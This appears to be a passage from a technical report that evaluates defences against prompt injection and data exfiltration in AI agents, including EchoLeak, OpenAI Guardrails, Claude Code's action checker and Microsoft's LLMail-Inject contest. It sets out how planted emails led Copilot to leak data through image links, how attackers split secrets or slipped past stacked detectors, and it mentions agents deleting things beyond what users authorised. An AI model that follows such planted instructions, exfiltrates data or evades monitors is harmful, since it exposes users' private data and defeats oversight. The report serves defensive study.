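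Google has not published a false-positive or false-negative rate for the critic or the page classifier in either account, so nobody outside Google can say how many attacks the critic stops or how often it vetoes a legitimate purchase. Parker says Google measures attack success internally with automated tests that generate malicious sites and show engineers whether each change helps. Google also offers up to $20,000 to outsiders who demonstrate a serious breach.

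### Four checks in OpenAI Guardrails

OpenAI Guardrails is a toolkit for developers building their own applications. They choose checks from a list and configure them in a file. The toolkit includes filters for offensive or off-topic text, as well as four checks relevant to injection, exfiltration and hallucination.

| Check | What it reads | How it decides | Threshold | Published benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
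| Injected tool calls | The user's goal, recent conversation, and a tool call or its output | An LLM judge assesses whether the call or output fits the goal | 0.7 in OpenAI's example | Two sets of agent conversations |
| Personal data | The user's input or the model's reply | Pattern recognition | None in the settings | None |
| Web addresses | Addresses found in the text | A list of permitted addresses | None | None |
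| Unsupported claims | The model's reply and the developer's documents | An LLM judge compares the claims with the documents | 0.7 suggested | 300 statements about company filings |

The first check runs before and after each tool call. In an example from OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the model proposes both a weather lookup and a bank transfer. The judge should flag the transfer as unrelated, and should also flag the weather tool's output if it includes the user's bank balance along with the temperature. The documentation summarises the judge's criteria but doesn't include its full prompt. The judge should flag unrelated calls, harmful operations nobody requested and unrelated private data, but not clumsy actions that still serve the user's goal. The judge returns a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the check blocks the call or output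 if the score reaches the developer's threshold.

OpenAI has published two different sets of results for this check. The original test used 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action. At a 1% false-positive rate, the default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, detected 98.6% of the misaligned conversations and GPT-5 detected 99.8%. In a later version of the documentation, OpenAI used 1,046 conversations from AgentDojo and 537 synthetic attacks. At the same false-positive rate, GPT-5 detected 58% and GPT-4.1 mini detected none.

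That zero makes the detector look worse than it is, because the later test had only 97 harmless conversations. With so few, a 1% limit on false alarms allows none, and a single harmless conversation with a top score can reduce the true-positive rate to zero. In the same results, when GPT-4.1 mini caught at least 95% of attacks, 99.86% of its alarms were real. If OpenAI pooled the two sets of attacks, that means about two false alarms among the 97 harmless conversations, or 2%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 7%.

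Nearly all the alarms were real because 94% of the conversations contained an attack. If only one in 1,000 had contained one, the same error rates would mean that only about 4% of the alarms were real. The AgentDojo attacks used a single fixed template, so the figures are weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who adapts. OpenAI doesn't report the error rates at 0.7, the threshold in its example.

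OpenAI's *Contains PII* (personally identifiable information) check looks for data with a recognisable form, such as email addresses and card numbers. The Python version uses Presidio, a Microsoft library. It can replace what it finds in a user's input with a placeholder, or block a reply that contains it. It looks for encoded data only if the developer turns that option on. The TypeScript version once treated any two capitalised words as a person's name, including "New York", but OpenAI removed that pattern from the defaults because of its high false-positive rate. Neither version would flag confidential project plans in an email to a supplier, because the check looks at the form of the data and not at who is entitled to it.

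OpenAI's *URL Filter* is a deterministic check that compares web addresses in a text with the developer's list of permitted sites. The list is empty by default, which blocks every address. The filter is stricter than Chrome's rule and suits an application that needs only a few known sites, but it would hardly work for a shopping agent.

The check for unsupported claims searches documents that the developer supplies. A judge model then decides whether they contradict or fail to support what the first model wrote. The check uses one judge, unlike hallucination checks that compare several models. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* tested it using 15 financial filings from Microsoft, Oracle and Ford and 300 statements. The filings contradicted or did not support half of the statements.

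At a threshold that caught 95% of the bad statements, 79% of GPT-4.1 mini's alarms were correct. Since the two groups were equal in size, this implies that it also flagged about 25% of the sound statements. By the same calculation, GPT-5, the larger and newer model, would have flagged about 47%. When the document collection grew from 1 to 105 megabytes, GPT-4.1 mini's implied false-positive rate rose from about 17% to 37%. OpenAI attributes this to searches that return passages on a similar topic but without the relevant fact. An assistant that answers from a large company archive would therefore need a carefully chosen subset of documents, or its users would have to tolerate many false alarms.

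### How the checks are combined

OpenAI's *Quickstart* divides the pipeline into one stage before the model runs, one while it runs and one for its output. Any check that finds a violation can raise an alarm by itself, so the toolkit in effect uses an any-vote rule, though each check can catch failures that the others don't look for.

If the injection check flags a tool call, the software by default blocks only that call and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. A developer can choose to halt the agent instead. The personal-data check can mask a card number and let the rest of the message through.

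Developers also have to decide what happens when a check breaks. By default, a check that fails to run is treated as having found nothing, and the application carries on. The same happens if the judge in the check for unsupported claims returns an answer in the wrong format. This default keeps a customer service bot running during a fault, but the strict setting, which stops the application with an error, seems better for an agent that can send money.

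The judges also take time. GPT-4.1 mini took a median of 1.5 seconds for the injection check and 7 seconds for the check on claims. At 1.5 seconds each, injection checks before and after every tool call would add about half a minute to a task with ten calls.

### What isolation gains and loses

A checker that sees untrusted content can examine the evidence behind an action, but it can also read the attack. *ToolSafe*, a January 2026 study of models that check tool calls, found that most of the checkers it tested did well when the user asked for something harmful, but much worse when an injection caused the harmful call. Many also flagged harmless calls because there was an injection somewhere in the agent's history, so an attacker could cause false alarms even when the agent had ignored the attack. A checker trained specifically for this task did better on both counts.

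The best published figures for an isolated checker come from Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). The checker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software removes tool outputs and the agent's explanations. A fast first stage answers yes or no, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flagged.

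| Stages used | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The software blocks an action only when both stages flag it. As expected with a unanimity rule, false alarms fell by a factor of about 20, while misses roughly tripled. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 overeager actions, real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user had authorised, such as deleting something that seemed to be in the way. The harmless calls were 10,000 real calls made by Anthropic employees, so the 0.4% is more reliable for programming work, though it may not carry over to shopping.

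Even with a 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks, a session with 100 harmless calls would have a 33% chance of at least one such block if errors were independent. Claude Code, like Chrome, returns a refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way. But a manipulated agent can also retry. If errors were independent, at least one of three attempted leaks would get past the checker 16% of the time, though repeated attempts at the same leak would probably get similar verdicts. Claude Code asks the user to step in after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Google has not published Chrome's limit.

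Isolation also hides facts that would justify an action. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks the agent to cancel a computing job without naming it. The agent looks up the jobs and picks one, but the checker cannot tell whether the job's name came from that search or from a guess. In Chrome, the same could happen if a user asked for the shirt a friend had recommended in an email. The critic might see only which shirt the agent was adding to the cart, so it could not tell whether that was the one the friend had recommended.

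However, the checker did worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's explanations and the tool outputs. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent's account too much influence. When Anthropic removed the user's messages along with the explanations and outputs, the checker missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

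A better approach may be to add facts from sources that an attacker is unlikely to control. After Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked auto mode in 2026, Anthropic gave the checker more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. Together with clearer rules on sharing data, this reduced the share of attacks the checker missed from 12% to 7%. It also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts per model succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence that the checker works. The attacks were fixed in advance and optimised against an older model, and the latest models already let through only 0.09% on average without auto mode.

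Neither kind of checker deals well with an attack that corrupts a value in an action the user wanted, as Bob's document does. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built 90 cases in which planted text tampers with the user's own task. In one, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item using the shop's order record, which authorises a refund of $899.99. The buyer's evidence gives a false amount of $1,074.99. A critic that sees the request and the proposed refund, but not the order record, cannot tell whether the amount is correct.

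Across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, such attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with one that checks tool calls against a policy. With a detector that removes injections from incoming text, attacks that openly stated a new objective succeeded only 2.4% of the time, but attacks that made a false claim about the current state still succeeded 12.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not test a checker like Chrome's, but their results suggest that one would need access to the authoritative record for the disputed value, which in a browser is often on a web page.

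### When the checker shares the first model's weakness

In October 2025 the security vendor HiddenLayer reported that text which manipulates a model can also manipulate an LLM judge of the same kind.

Keeping the judge away from the text removes this danger, but the two models can still share other weaknesses. Chrome's planner and critic are both built on Gemini. If both misinterpret an ambiguous request the same way, the critic will approve the planner's mistake even when there is no attack. Google has not published how often this happens.

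*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested a defence for medical systems in which several agents discuss a patient's case and an attacker may have put false information in the record. A screener flags suspicious records for a checker, which keeps a note only if its model can confirm it. The checker runs on the same model as the agents, so it shares their gaps in knowledge. The screener flagged 96% of the records with injected text, and the checker then rejected the injected text in 87% of them. In records without injected text, the defence intervened about 1% of the time and changed 0.2% of correct answers.

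Those error rates are low, but the checker also discarded true notes when the model lacked the knowledge to confirm them. In one test on medical exam questions with a Qwen model, accuracy was 89% without a note, 98% with a true note, and 93% with a true note and the checker. On the hardest set of questions, where the agents most needed outside information, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the checker, but only to 52% with it.

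A developer using OpenAI Guardrails can reduce this dependence by pairing models from different companies, since the toolkit works with any provider that has an OpenAI-compatible API. The check for unsupported claims still requires an OpenAI model, but it gives the judge documents to check claims against, so the judge doesn't have to rely on its training. OpenAI does not report whether its judges do worse on text written by their own model family, which a developer would need to know before choosing a pair.

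## EchoLeak: screening for data exfiltration

In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and its other office software. An attacker could have used a single email to an employee to obtain internal data that Copilot could read. Aim Security found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. Its test attack got past all three screening layers that Microsoft had placed between such an email and a leak.

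### What one email could cause

Copilot answers questions by searching the user's emails, files and chats and passing the results to a language model. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs from public documents how an attacker's email can make Copilot leak internal data. An employee receives the email and later asks Copilot about an internal matter. Copilot's search returns the email together with internal material, and the model follows the instructions in the email. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains some of the internal data. The employee's software loads the image automatically, and the request for it sends the data to the attacker.

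The employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link, but does have to use Copilot. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the data an attacker could access includes chat histories, OneDrive and SharePoint documents, and Teams conversations. Aim co-founder Adir Gruss told the publication that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations exposed.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, attributes such leaks to a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. An assistant that answers email from outsiders can hardly work without the first two, so much of the defence has to come from restricting how it sends data out.

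### Three layers, two kinds of failure

The first layer was a classifier that screened incoming content for injections. Aim's email was worded as an ordinary business request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through. Any trained classifier can produce this kind of false negative.

The other two layers were rules. One removed external links from Copilot's answers but recognised only some ways of writing a link. The other was a browser policy that allowed images only from listed sites. It blocked images from the attacker's own site, but the list included a Microsoft service that fetched content from other addresses on request, so the data could leave through that service.

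Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft's protections failed "because AI is so unpredictable" and because there were so many places to attack. Unpredictability may explain why the classifier failed, but the link filter and the image policy involved no model judgment and failed because they were incomplete. Microsoft (2025), describing its defences a month after the disclosure, prefers deterministic checks because they can guarantee that a particular attack fails, but as EchoLeak showed, that guarantee covers only the attacks the rule's designers anticipated.

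### The fix, and whether anyone was harmed

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Gruss, Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published its advisory on 11 June. In the public record reproduced by GCVE (2025), Microsoft rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rates it at 7.5.

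The advisory doesn't describe the fix. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from external content before the model reads it, and that Microsoft added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in certain situations. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it uses rules to block known exfiltration routes, such as images and certain untrusted links, and looks for variants whenever someone reports a new route. It has also strengthened the first layer. Since July 2026, Microsoft has quarantined emails that Defender identifies with high confidence as prompt injections, by default for customers on its more expensive plans (Microsoft, 2026).

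There is no evidence that the flaw harmed any customer. Microsoft listed the flaw as not exploited in its advisory, which is copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Microsoft didn't explain in the advisory how it checked, and customers may be unable to check for themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company network might have had no trace of it.

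Similar flaws have kept appearing in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a leak through a clickable link, which a researcher discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In June 2026, The Next Web reported SearchLeak, in which a single click on a genuine microsoft.com link could have exposed emails and files. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another flaw, which Microsoft patched in August 2026. Microsoft has fixed all three, but the pattern suggests that closing routes one at a time leaves others open.

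### The ways out of an assistant

An assistant can send data out through four main channels, and they differ in how much the user has to do.

| Channel | How the data leaves | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments | The model writes data into an email, web request or upload | Nothing, unless the software asks for approval |
| Links | A web address in the answer contains the data | Clicks the link |
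| Automatically loaded images | The image's address contains the data | Nothing |
| Replies | The text itself contains the data | Nothing, if the attacker can read the reply |

The last channel matters most when the attacker is the user, as with a company's public chatbot. An office assistant replies to the data's rightful owner, so checking only the visible text of its replies will miss most leaks.

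*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B that automatically fetched a web page containing instructions to send a secret to an outside server. The agent contacted the server in 88% of 480 runs, and in 95% of the successful attacks its final reply looked harmless. The test conditions favoured the attacker, with secrets in plain view and almost no safety instructions, and newer models would probably resist more often than the 88% suggests. The 95% is more instructive, because a successful attacker has little reason to let the leak show in the reply.

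Conversely, screening only incoming text can miss data being sent out. In April 2026, Zhang and Pei reported in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* that filters on retrieved text did not stop a tampered-with model from leaking data through its tool calls, which those filters did not inspect. A check on outgoing data therefore has to cover every channel, including the arguments of tools that appear only to fetch information, because a search query or web address sends data to whoever runs the site.

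### Matching patterns

The simplest content check searches outgoing text for known secrets or, like the personal-data check in OpenAI Guardrails, for data with a recognisable form. It works well when the model copies a secret exactly, but misses one that the model has encoded or put into ordinary prose. It also wrongly flags data that the user meant to send, such as a card number in a hotel booking.

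*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) tested exact string matching and semantic matching, which compares the meaning of texts, on text generated by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. String matching scored a leaking item above a harmless one 73% of the time, and semantic matching did so 90% of the time. Their false-positive rates were similar, at 8% and 9%. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to label unsafe text, had a false-positive rate of 18%, perhaps because it was not built to look for leaks.

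Lan and colleagues also tried two pattern checks on web requests. One blocked addresses containing words such as "password" or "token", and the other blocked long strings that looked random. No data got out with either in place, but this is weak evidence that the filters work, because the agent also made fewer attempts. It tried to send the secret in all 30 runs without a defence, in 23% of runs with the word filter, and in none with the randomness filter, so the randomness filter was never tested. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking strings when that filter was active. But a filter that inspects a request after the model has written it shouldn't affect whether the model writes it, so the cause is unclear.

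The rate at which these filters block legitimate requests was not measured. It could be high, since ordinary login pages often have "token" or "auth" in their addresses, and many harmless links contain long random identifiers.

### Planted markers

A marker string, often called a canary or honeytoken, is a piece of text that has no legitimate reason to leave the system. A developer might put a fake password next to the real ones and raise an alarm if it appears in anything outgoing. A long random marker almost never turns up by chance, so false alarms should be very rare. However, this method detects a leak only if the leaked text includes the marker.

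Suppose the model's context contains *m* real passwords and *k* fake ones, and the attacker obtains one of them at random. Let β be the chance that the detector misses a fake password that has leaked. Chauhan and Revankar give the probability of detection as

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β).

In tests, the detector caught 99% of leaked markers, so the miss rate β was 0.01. If an attacker takes one password at random from a set of one real password and four fakes, the probability of detection would be 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. If the attacker takes all five, it rises to about 99%. But if something in the context shows which password works, the attacker can take only that one, and the probability falls to zero. Markers placed among passwords also don't help detect the leak of a confidential document stored elsewhere.

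These limits help explain why markers did much worse on whole attacks than on leaked markers. The table gives Chauhan and Revankar's results on 1,000 harmless prompts and on attack prompts from public injection benchmarks.

| Detector | Attack prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Filter on generated text | 55% | 8% |
| Planted markers | 30% | 0% |
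| Markers and incoming filter | 82% | 15% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 88% | 1.5% |
| Probe, markers and a running total of leakage | 94% | 1.8% |

Adding markers to the incoming filter raised detection from 60% to 82% without adding false alarms. If the markers and the filter had missed attacks independently, flagging anything that either one caught would have detected only 72%. They must therefore have tended to catch different attacks, which makes sense because they look at different evidence.

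The probe was the best single detector because it runs before the model writes anything, so encoding the output doesn't hide the leak from it. But it needs access to activations, which companies selling closed models don't provide, and in these tests the system had the locations of the secrets in the context. If one item in 1,000 were an attack, about 5% of the full combination's alarms would be real, compared with 0.7% for the filter on generated text.

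These detectors also did not cover tool arguments, a gap that Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot. The most detailed error rates for this kind of screening therefore exclude the channel that an agent with email and web tools uses most.

Markers can also fail for simpler reasons. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested the marker checks in two open-source toolkits, Vigil and Rebuff, against 11,000 prompts that made an application based on GPT-3.5 reveal its system instructions. Each toolkit places a random string before the instructions and looks for it in the reply. With default settings, the checks caught between 0% and 1% of each type of attack, evidently because a model can repeat its instructions without the string in front of them.

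Gakh and Bahsi then changed Rebuff's check by telling the model to include the marker whenever someone asked for its instructions. Detection improved greatly, to between 41% and 94% depending on the type of attack, but the check now works only if a manipulated model follows one more instruction. The test also used an old model and covered the theft of instructions, so it is weak evidence of how well markers would protect a user's files.

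Developers can hide a mark in a file's formatting instead of its text. But language-model pipelines routinely extract plain text, and *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that this usually removes such marks, as does copying and pasting.

### Leaks spread over several messages

A check that examines each message separately can miss a secret sent in pieces. When Lan and colleagues used a web page to request the data in four parts, the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisably sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%. The attack also became less reliable, with the agent contacting the attacker's server in 77% of runs instead of 99%. Lan and colleagues report a rate of 16% for the first three requests together. Under their definition, this cannot be lower than the 26% for the first request alone, because a leak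 in the first request is also a leak in the first three. Their exact rates for split leaks therefore need caution.

Chauhan and Revankar tested detectors on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight turns that leaked a little of a secret. Exact string matching caught none of them, planted markers caught 6%, and Llama Guard caught 12%. They then tried a monitor that estimates how many bits of the secret each reply reveals and blocks the conversation when the running total reaches 10 bits. It caught 90% of the conversations, typically at the ninth turn, with no wrongful blocks.

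The estimation method caps the score for any one reply at log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. The total therefore can't reach the 10-bit limit before the third reply, so catching a secret leaked in a single reply requires another detector. The conversations that the monitor missed leaked early and ended before the total reached the limit. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation, unless the developer stores it across sessions. The test is small and Chauhan and Revankar built it themselves, so the 90% figure suggests that keeping a total helps but isn't a reliable estimate of the rate in use.

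### Comparing the content with the request

A checker model can assess whether the user's request calls for sending particular data to a particular recipient. If the user wants to tell a supplier the delivery date and the draft also gives the company's profit margin, the checker can flag the margin even though it has no recognisable form and the drafting model has paraphrased it. None of the checks described so far can do this reliably.

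The judge will still miss data it can't decode and small pieces of data that look harmless by themselves. A vague request, such as "Send Ana whatever she needs", gives it little to compare a draft with, so it must either accept the draft or interrupt the user. Like any checker that reads untrusted text, it can also be manipulated.

There is little evidence about how often such judges err on office work. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends "critic agents" that audit inputs and outputs and warns that probabilistic defences may block legitimate actions, but it gives no rates. Neither Chauhan and Revankar nor Lan and colleagues tested a judge that sees the user's request. The closest figures are the error rates of Claude Code's checker, but they come from programming, where it may be easier to tell whether an action fits the request than in business correspondence.

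### Limits on destinations

A destination limit checks only where data is being sent, whatever the content. Lan and colleagues tested a list of four permitted domains. The agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the list blocked every attempt. This result is easier to interpret than those for the two content filters because the agent did attempt the leak. But the test was easy, since the attacker's domain was not on the list, and zero leaks in 30 runs is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 10%.

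Paraphrasing, encoding or splitting the data makes no difference to such a rule. The rule fails when a permitted destination passes data on, as in EchoLeak. Lan and colleagues mention both redirects on trusted sites and attackers' takeovers of legitimate ones. Some permitted destinations are also public, so anyone can read what the agent writes there. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that can write to public code repositories. A developer therefore has to check both who owns each listed service and what it does with the data it receives.

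An attacker may also hide data in the wording or layout of a harmless-looking message to a permitted address. Metere (2026) argues in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* that destination lists and content scanners both miss this. Metere, whose company builds a tool for the purpose, proposes normalising or rephrasing outgoing messages to destroy anything hidden in them. Rephrasing preserves the meaning, so it would not remove a secret stated openly. Few companies would also want software to reword their contracts. No filter can eliminate leakage, because an agent can always signal one bit by sending or withholding a message.

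### Judging content or restricting destinations

There is a strong case for restricting where links and images in an assistant's answers can point. An office assistant rarely needs to load a picture from an unknown site, so a strict rule would disrupt little legitimate use. In a table of defences against EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral likewise expect strict limits on addresses and image sources to stop the automatic leak, and expect detectors of personal data and suspicious addresses to fail. They base these predictions on reasoning about the published attack and ran no experiments.

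The rule is more disruptive when it covers things people use. Amazon dealt with a leak in Q, its assistant for businesses, by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI*. This presumably made it harder for employees to open the harmless sources behind an answer. Similarly, an email assistant limited to known contacts couldn't reply to a new customer. Asking the user to approve each exception partly solves the problem. Copilot in Outlook, for instance, drafts emails but leaves the user to send them. Approval is practical for a few emails a day, but Lan and colleagues doubt that it can work for every web request, because users often can't tell whether a technical-sounding request is legitimate.

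Content checks raise more false alarms. Chauhan and Revankar's filter on generated text has an 8% false-positive rate, so it would wrongly flag about four messages a day for an assistant that sent 50 harmless ones. But only a content check can catch some leaks, such as when the assistant tells a genuine supplier, who is a legitimate recipient, the company's profit margin.

A developer of an email assistant would therefore do best to restrict images, links and web requests by rule, and to use the judge only for messages to permitted recipients. The judge then has fewer items to examine, and a draft flagged by mistake can go back to the user. An agent that researches topics on the open web is harder to protect, because restricting it to a short list of sites would defeat its purpose and every address it visits can carry data out. It may be safer to limit the private data such an agent can read.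 Microsoft lets organisations label sensitive files so that Copilot won't summarise them, but employees then can't ask Copilot about those files.

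## LLMail-Inject: stacked detectors against human attackers

When Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025, Microsoft was already running a public contest about the same kind of attack. In the contest, LLMail-Inject, participants planted instructions in an email to make a simulated assistant send a message its user had not asked for. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 839 participants and 208,095 different emails. Participants attacked several detectors, alone and in combination, so the results show how many attacks a stack of detectors misses and how many attackers eventually get past it.

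### How the contest worked

In each test, a simulated user made a fixed request, the software fetched emails, including the attacker's, and the model answered. It could also call a tool to send email. At level 1 the user asked for a summary of two emails, and at level 2 for a summary of ten. At level 3 the user asked about a project, so the attacker's email also had to rank among the ten most relevant to the question. At these three levels, the attacker won if the model emailed a specified word to a specified address. Level 4 worked like level 3, but the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email, which made it a test of data exfiltration.

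Teams chose a level, one of two models (Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) and one of five defences, which gave 40 combinations. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, attackers knew all the defences and could adapt to each. After every attempt, they learned whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a detector had flagged it, whether the model had called the sending tool, and whether the address and content were right. They couldn't see the model's reply, and failed attempts carried no penalty.

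The main phase ran from 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025. Teams made 370,724 submissions, of which 3,018 (0.8%) succeeded. In a second phase, from 13 March to 17 April 2025, Microsoft strengthened the defences, and 306 of 90,916 submissions (0.3%) succeeded. Some submissions only probed the system, so these figures understate the success rate of serious attacks.

### The defences

Spotlighting marks untrusted text in a prompt so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., 2024) describes three versions, which put markers around the untrusted text, replace every space in it with an unusual character, or encode all of it. The prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything marked in this way. The contest combined the first two versions, using random strings that the attackers didn't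 know.

Spotlighting does not classify text as acceptable or unacceptable, so it is not a detector and raises no false alarms. It can still make text harder for a model to use. Phi-3 seemed to process the marked emails so poorly that Abdelnabi and colleagues excluded the pairing of Phi-3 with spotlighting from their analysis.

The text classifier was Prompt Shield, which Microsoft trained on a private dataset. The LLM judge was prompted to guard an email assistant by finding text intended to change what the assistant did. The prompt also included a note that business emails often contain requests meant for people.

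TaskTracker is a probe that checks whether a model's task has changed. It records the model's activations after the model reads the user's request and again after it reads the emails, and a linear classifier examines the difference. If the emails have given the model something new to do, the activations should shift in a recognisable way. The probed model need not be the one that answers the user. The contest also used TaskTracker to protect GPT-4o-mini by probing Phi-3 as it read the same emails.

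The fifth option, the full stack, applied all the defences at once. To succeed, an email had to get past every detector and still make the model send the message. This amounts to an any-vote rule, since a flag from any one detector was enough to stop the attack.

### False alarms on real email

Abdelnabi and colleagues set the detectors' thresholds and worded the judge's prompt so that each detector flagged fewer than 5% of the harmless texts in their test sets. They left out some public classifiers that raised far too many false alarms. Many of the test texts were short synthetic emails, so they later ran the detectors on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron.

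The text classifier flagged none of the Enron emails. TaskTracker flagged 4.0% when it ran on Phi-3 and 5.7% on the newer Phi-4, and the judge flagged 5.0%. Overall, 10.0% of the emails set off at least one detector. If false alarms had been independent, that figure would have been 14%, so some harmless emails must have set off more than one detector.

Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that a 10% false-positive rate is too high for a working product. If false alarms were independent across emails, a request that fetched ten harmless emails would trigger at least one alarm 65% of the time. With one attack in every 1,000 emails, only about 1% of the stack's alarms would be real, even if it caught every attack.

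### What each detector caught

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran every detector on each distinct email that had caused a model to call the sending tool, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. The table shows the share each detector caught.

| Detector | First-phase attacks caught | Second-phase attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, version 1 | 60.4% | 42.5% |
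| Text classifier, version 2 | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The replay used a threshold of 0.99 for the classifier and TaskTracker, at which neither flagged any of the synthetic harmless emails. The Enron rates come from the thresholds used in the contest. Because the thresholds differ, the two sets of figures shouldn't be paired, except for the judge, which has no threshold.

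TaskTracker had looked better on its developers' own test. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues found in *Get my drift?* (2024) that it ranked texts with a planted instruction above clean ones more than 99% of the time, on six models and on types of attack absent from its training data. Those attacks were static, but when people revised emails to avoid detection, the Phi-3 version missed almost a quarter of them. Part of the gap may come from the strict threshold, since a detector that ranks texts well can still miss many attacks when it is set to raise almost no false alarms.

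The ranking of the detectors also changed between phases. The judge's miss rate rose from 0.6% to 3.5%, while the miss rate of the Phi-4 version of TaskTracker fell from 12% to 0.2%. The contest results don't show why TaskTracker improved. One possibility is that only forceful injections still worked against the second phase's stricter instructions to the assistant, and that such injections changed the activations more.

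The judge's first-phase result is impressive, but it comes from one prompt written for one application. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections depending on which of four prompt wordings it used, with false-positive rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that their judge did well because it looked for attacks in the context of an email assistant, where an attempt to send a message is suspicious. It was also the most expensive of their detectors to run.

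### How often the detectors missed the same attacks

Abdelnabi and colleagues also calculated how many first-phase attacks different combinations would catch under an any-vote rule. The judge, version 1 of the classifier and the Phi-3 and Phi-4 versions of TaskTracker together caught 99.8%. If their errors had been independent, the share missed by all four would have been the product of their separate miss rates:

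0.396 × 0.239 × 0.119 × 0.006 ≈ 0.00007, or 0.007%.

Together, the four detectors missed about 0.2% of the 25,323 attacks, or about 50. If their misses were independent, they would have missed about two. The actual miss rate is some thirty times as high, though the published rates are rounded, so the true factor could be anywhere from about 20 to 40. The same calculation for smaller combinations shows where the overlap in misses comes from.

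| Detectors combined | Missed if errors were independent | Actually missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 1.2 |
| Classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 4.7% | 7.6% | 1.6 |
| Both versions of TaskTracker | 2.8% | 7.3% | 2.6 |
| Classifier and both versions of TaskTracker | 1.1% | 4.4% | 3.9 |
| Judge and classifier | 0.24% | 0.4% | 1.7 |
| Judge and TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 0.07% | 0.3% | 4.2 |
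| All four | 0.007% | 0.2% | 30 |

The two versions of TaskTracker overlap more with each other than with the classifier, as expected, since they use the same method. The judge's misses overlap with those of the other three detectors. Together, those three missed 4.4% of all attacks but about a third of those that got past the judge, so they back up the judge less well than their overall miss rate suggests.

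The classifier and the Phi-3 version of TaskTracker made nearly independent errors even though Microsoft trained TaskTracker partly on the same private dataset as the classifier, so the shared data can't have mattered much for that pair. Some emails are probably hard for any detector. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that several successful attacks looked like normal correspondence, and harmless business email often contains instructions too.

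The attackers must also have created some of the overlap, because teams attacking the full stack kept revising their emails until every detector missed them. The same detectors might have looked more independent if nobody had attacked the full stack. The published rates don't separate this effect from weaknesses the detectors already shared, though the public dataset records which defence each email targeted. An attack tuned against one detector doesn't always fool another kind. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), such an attack halved the recall of an activation probe but barely changed that of a text classifier.

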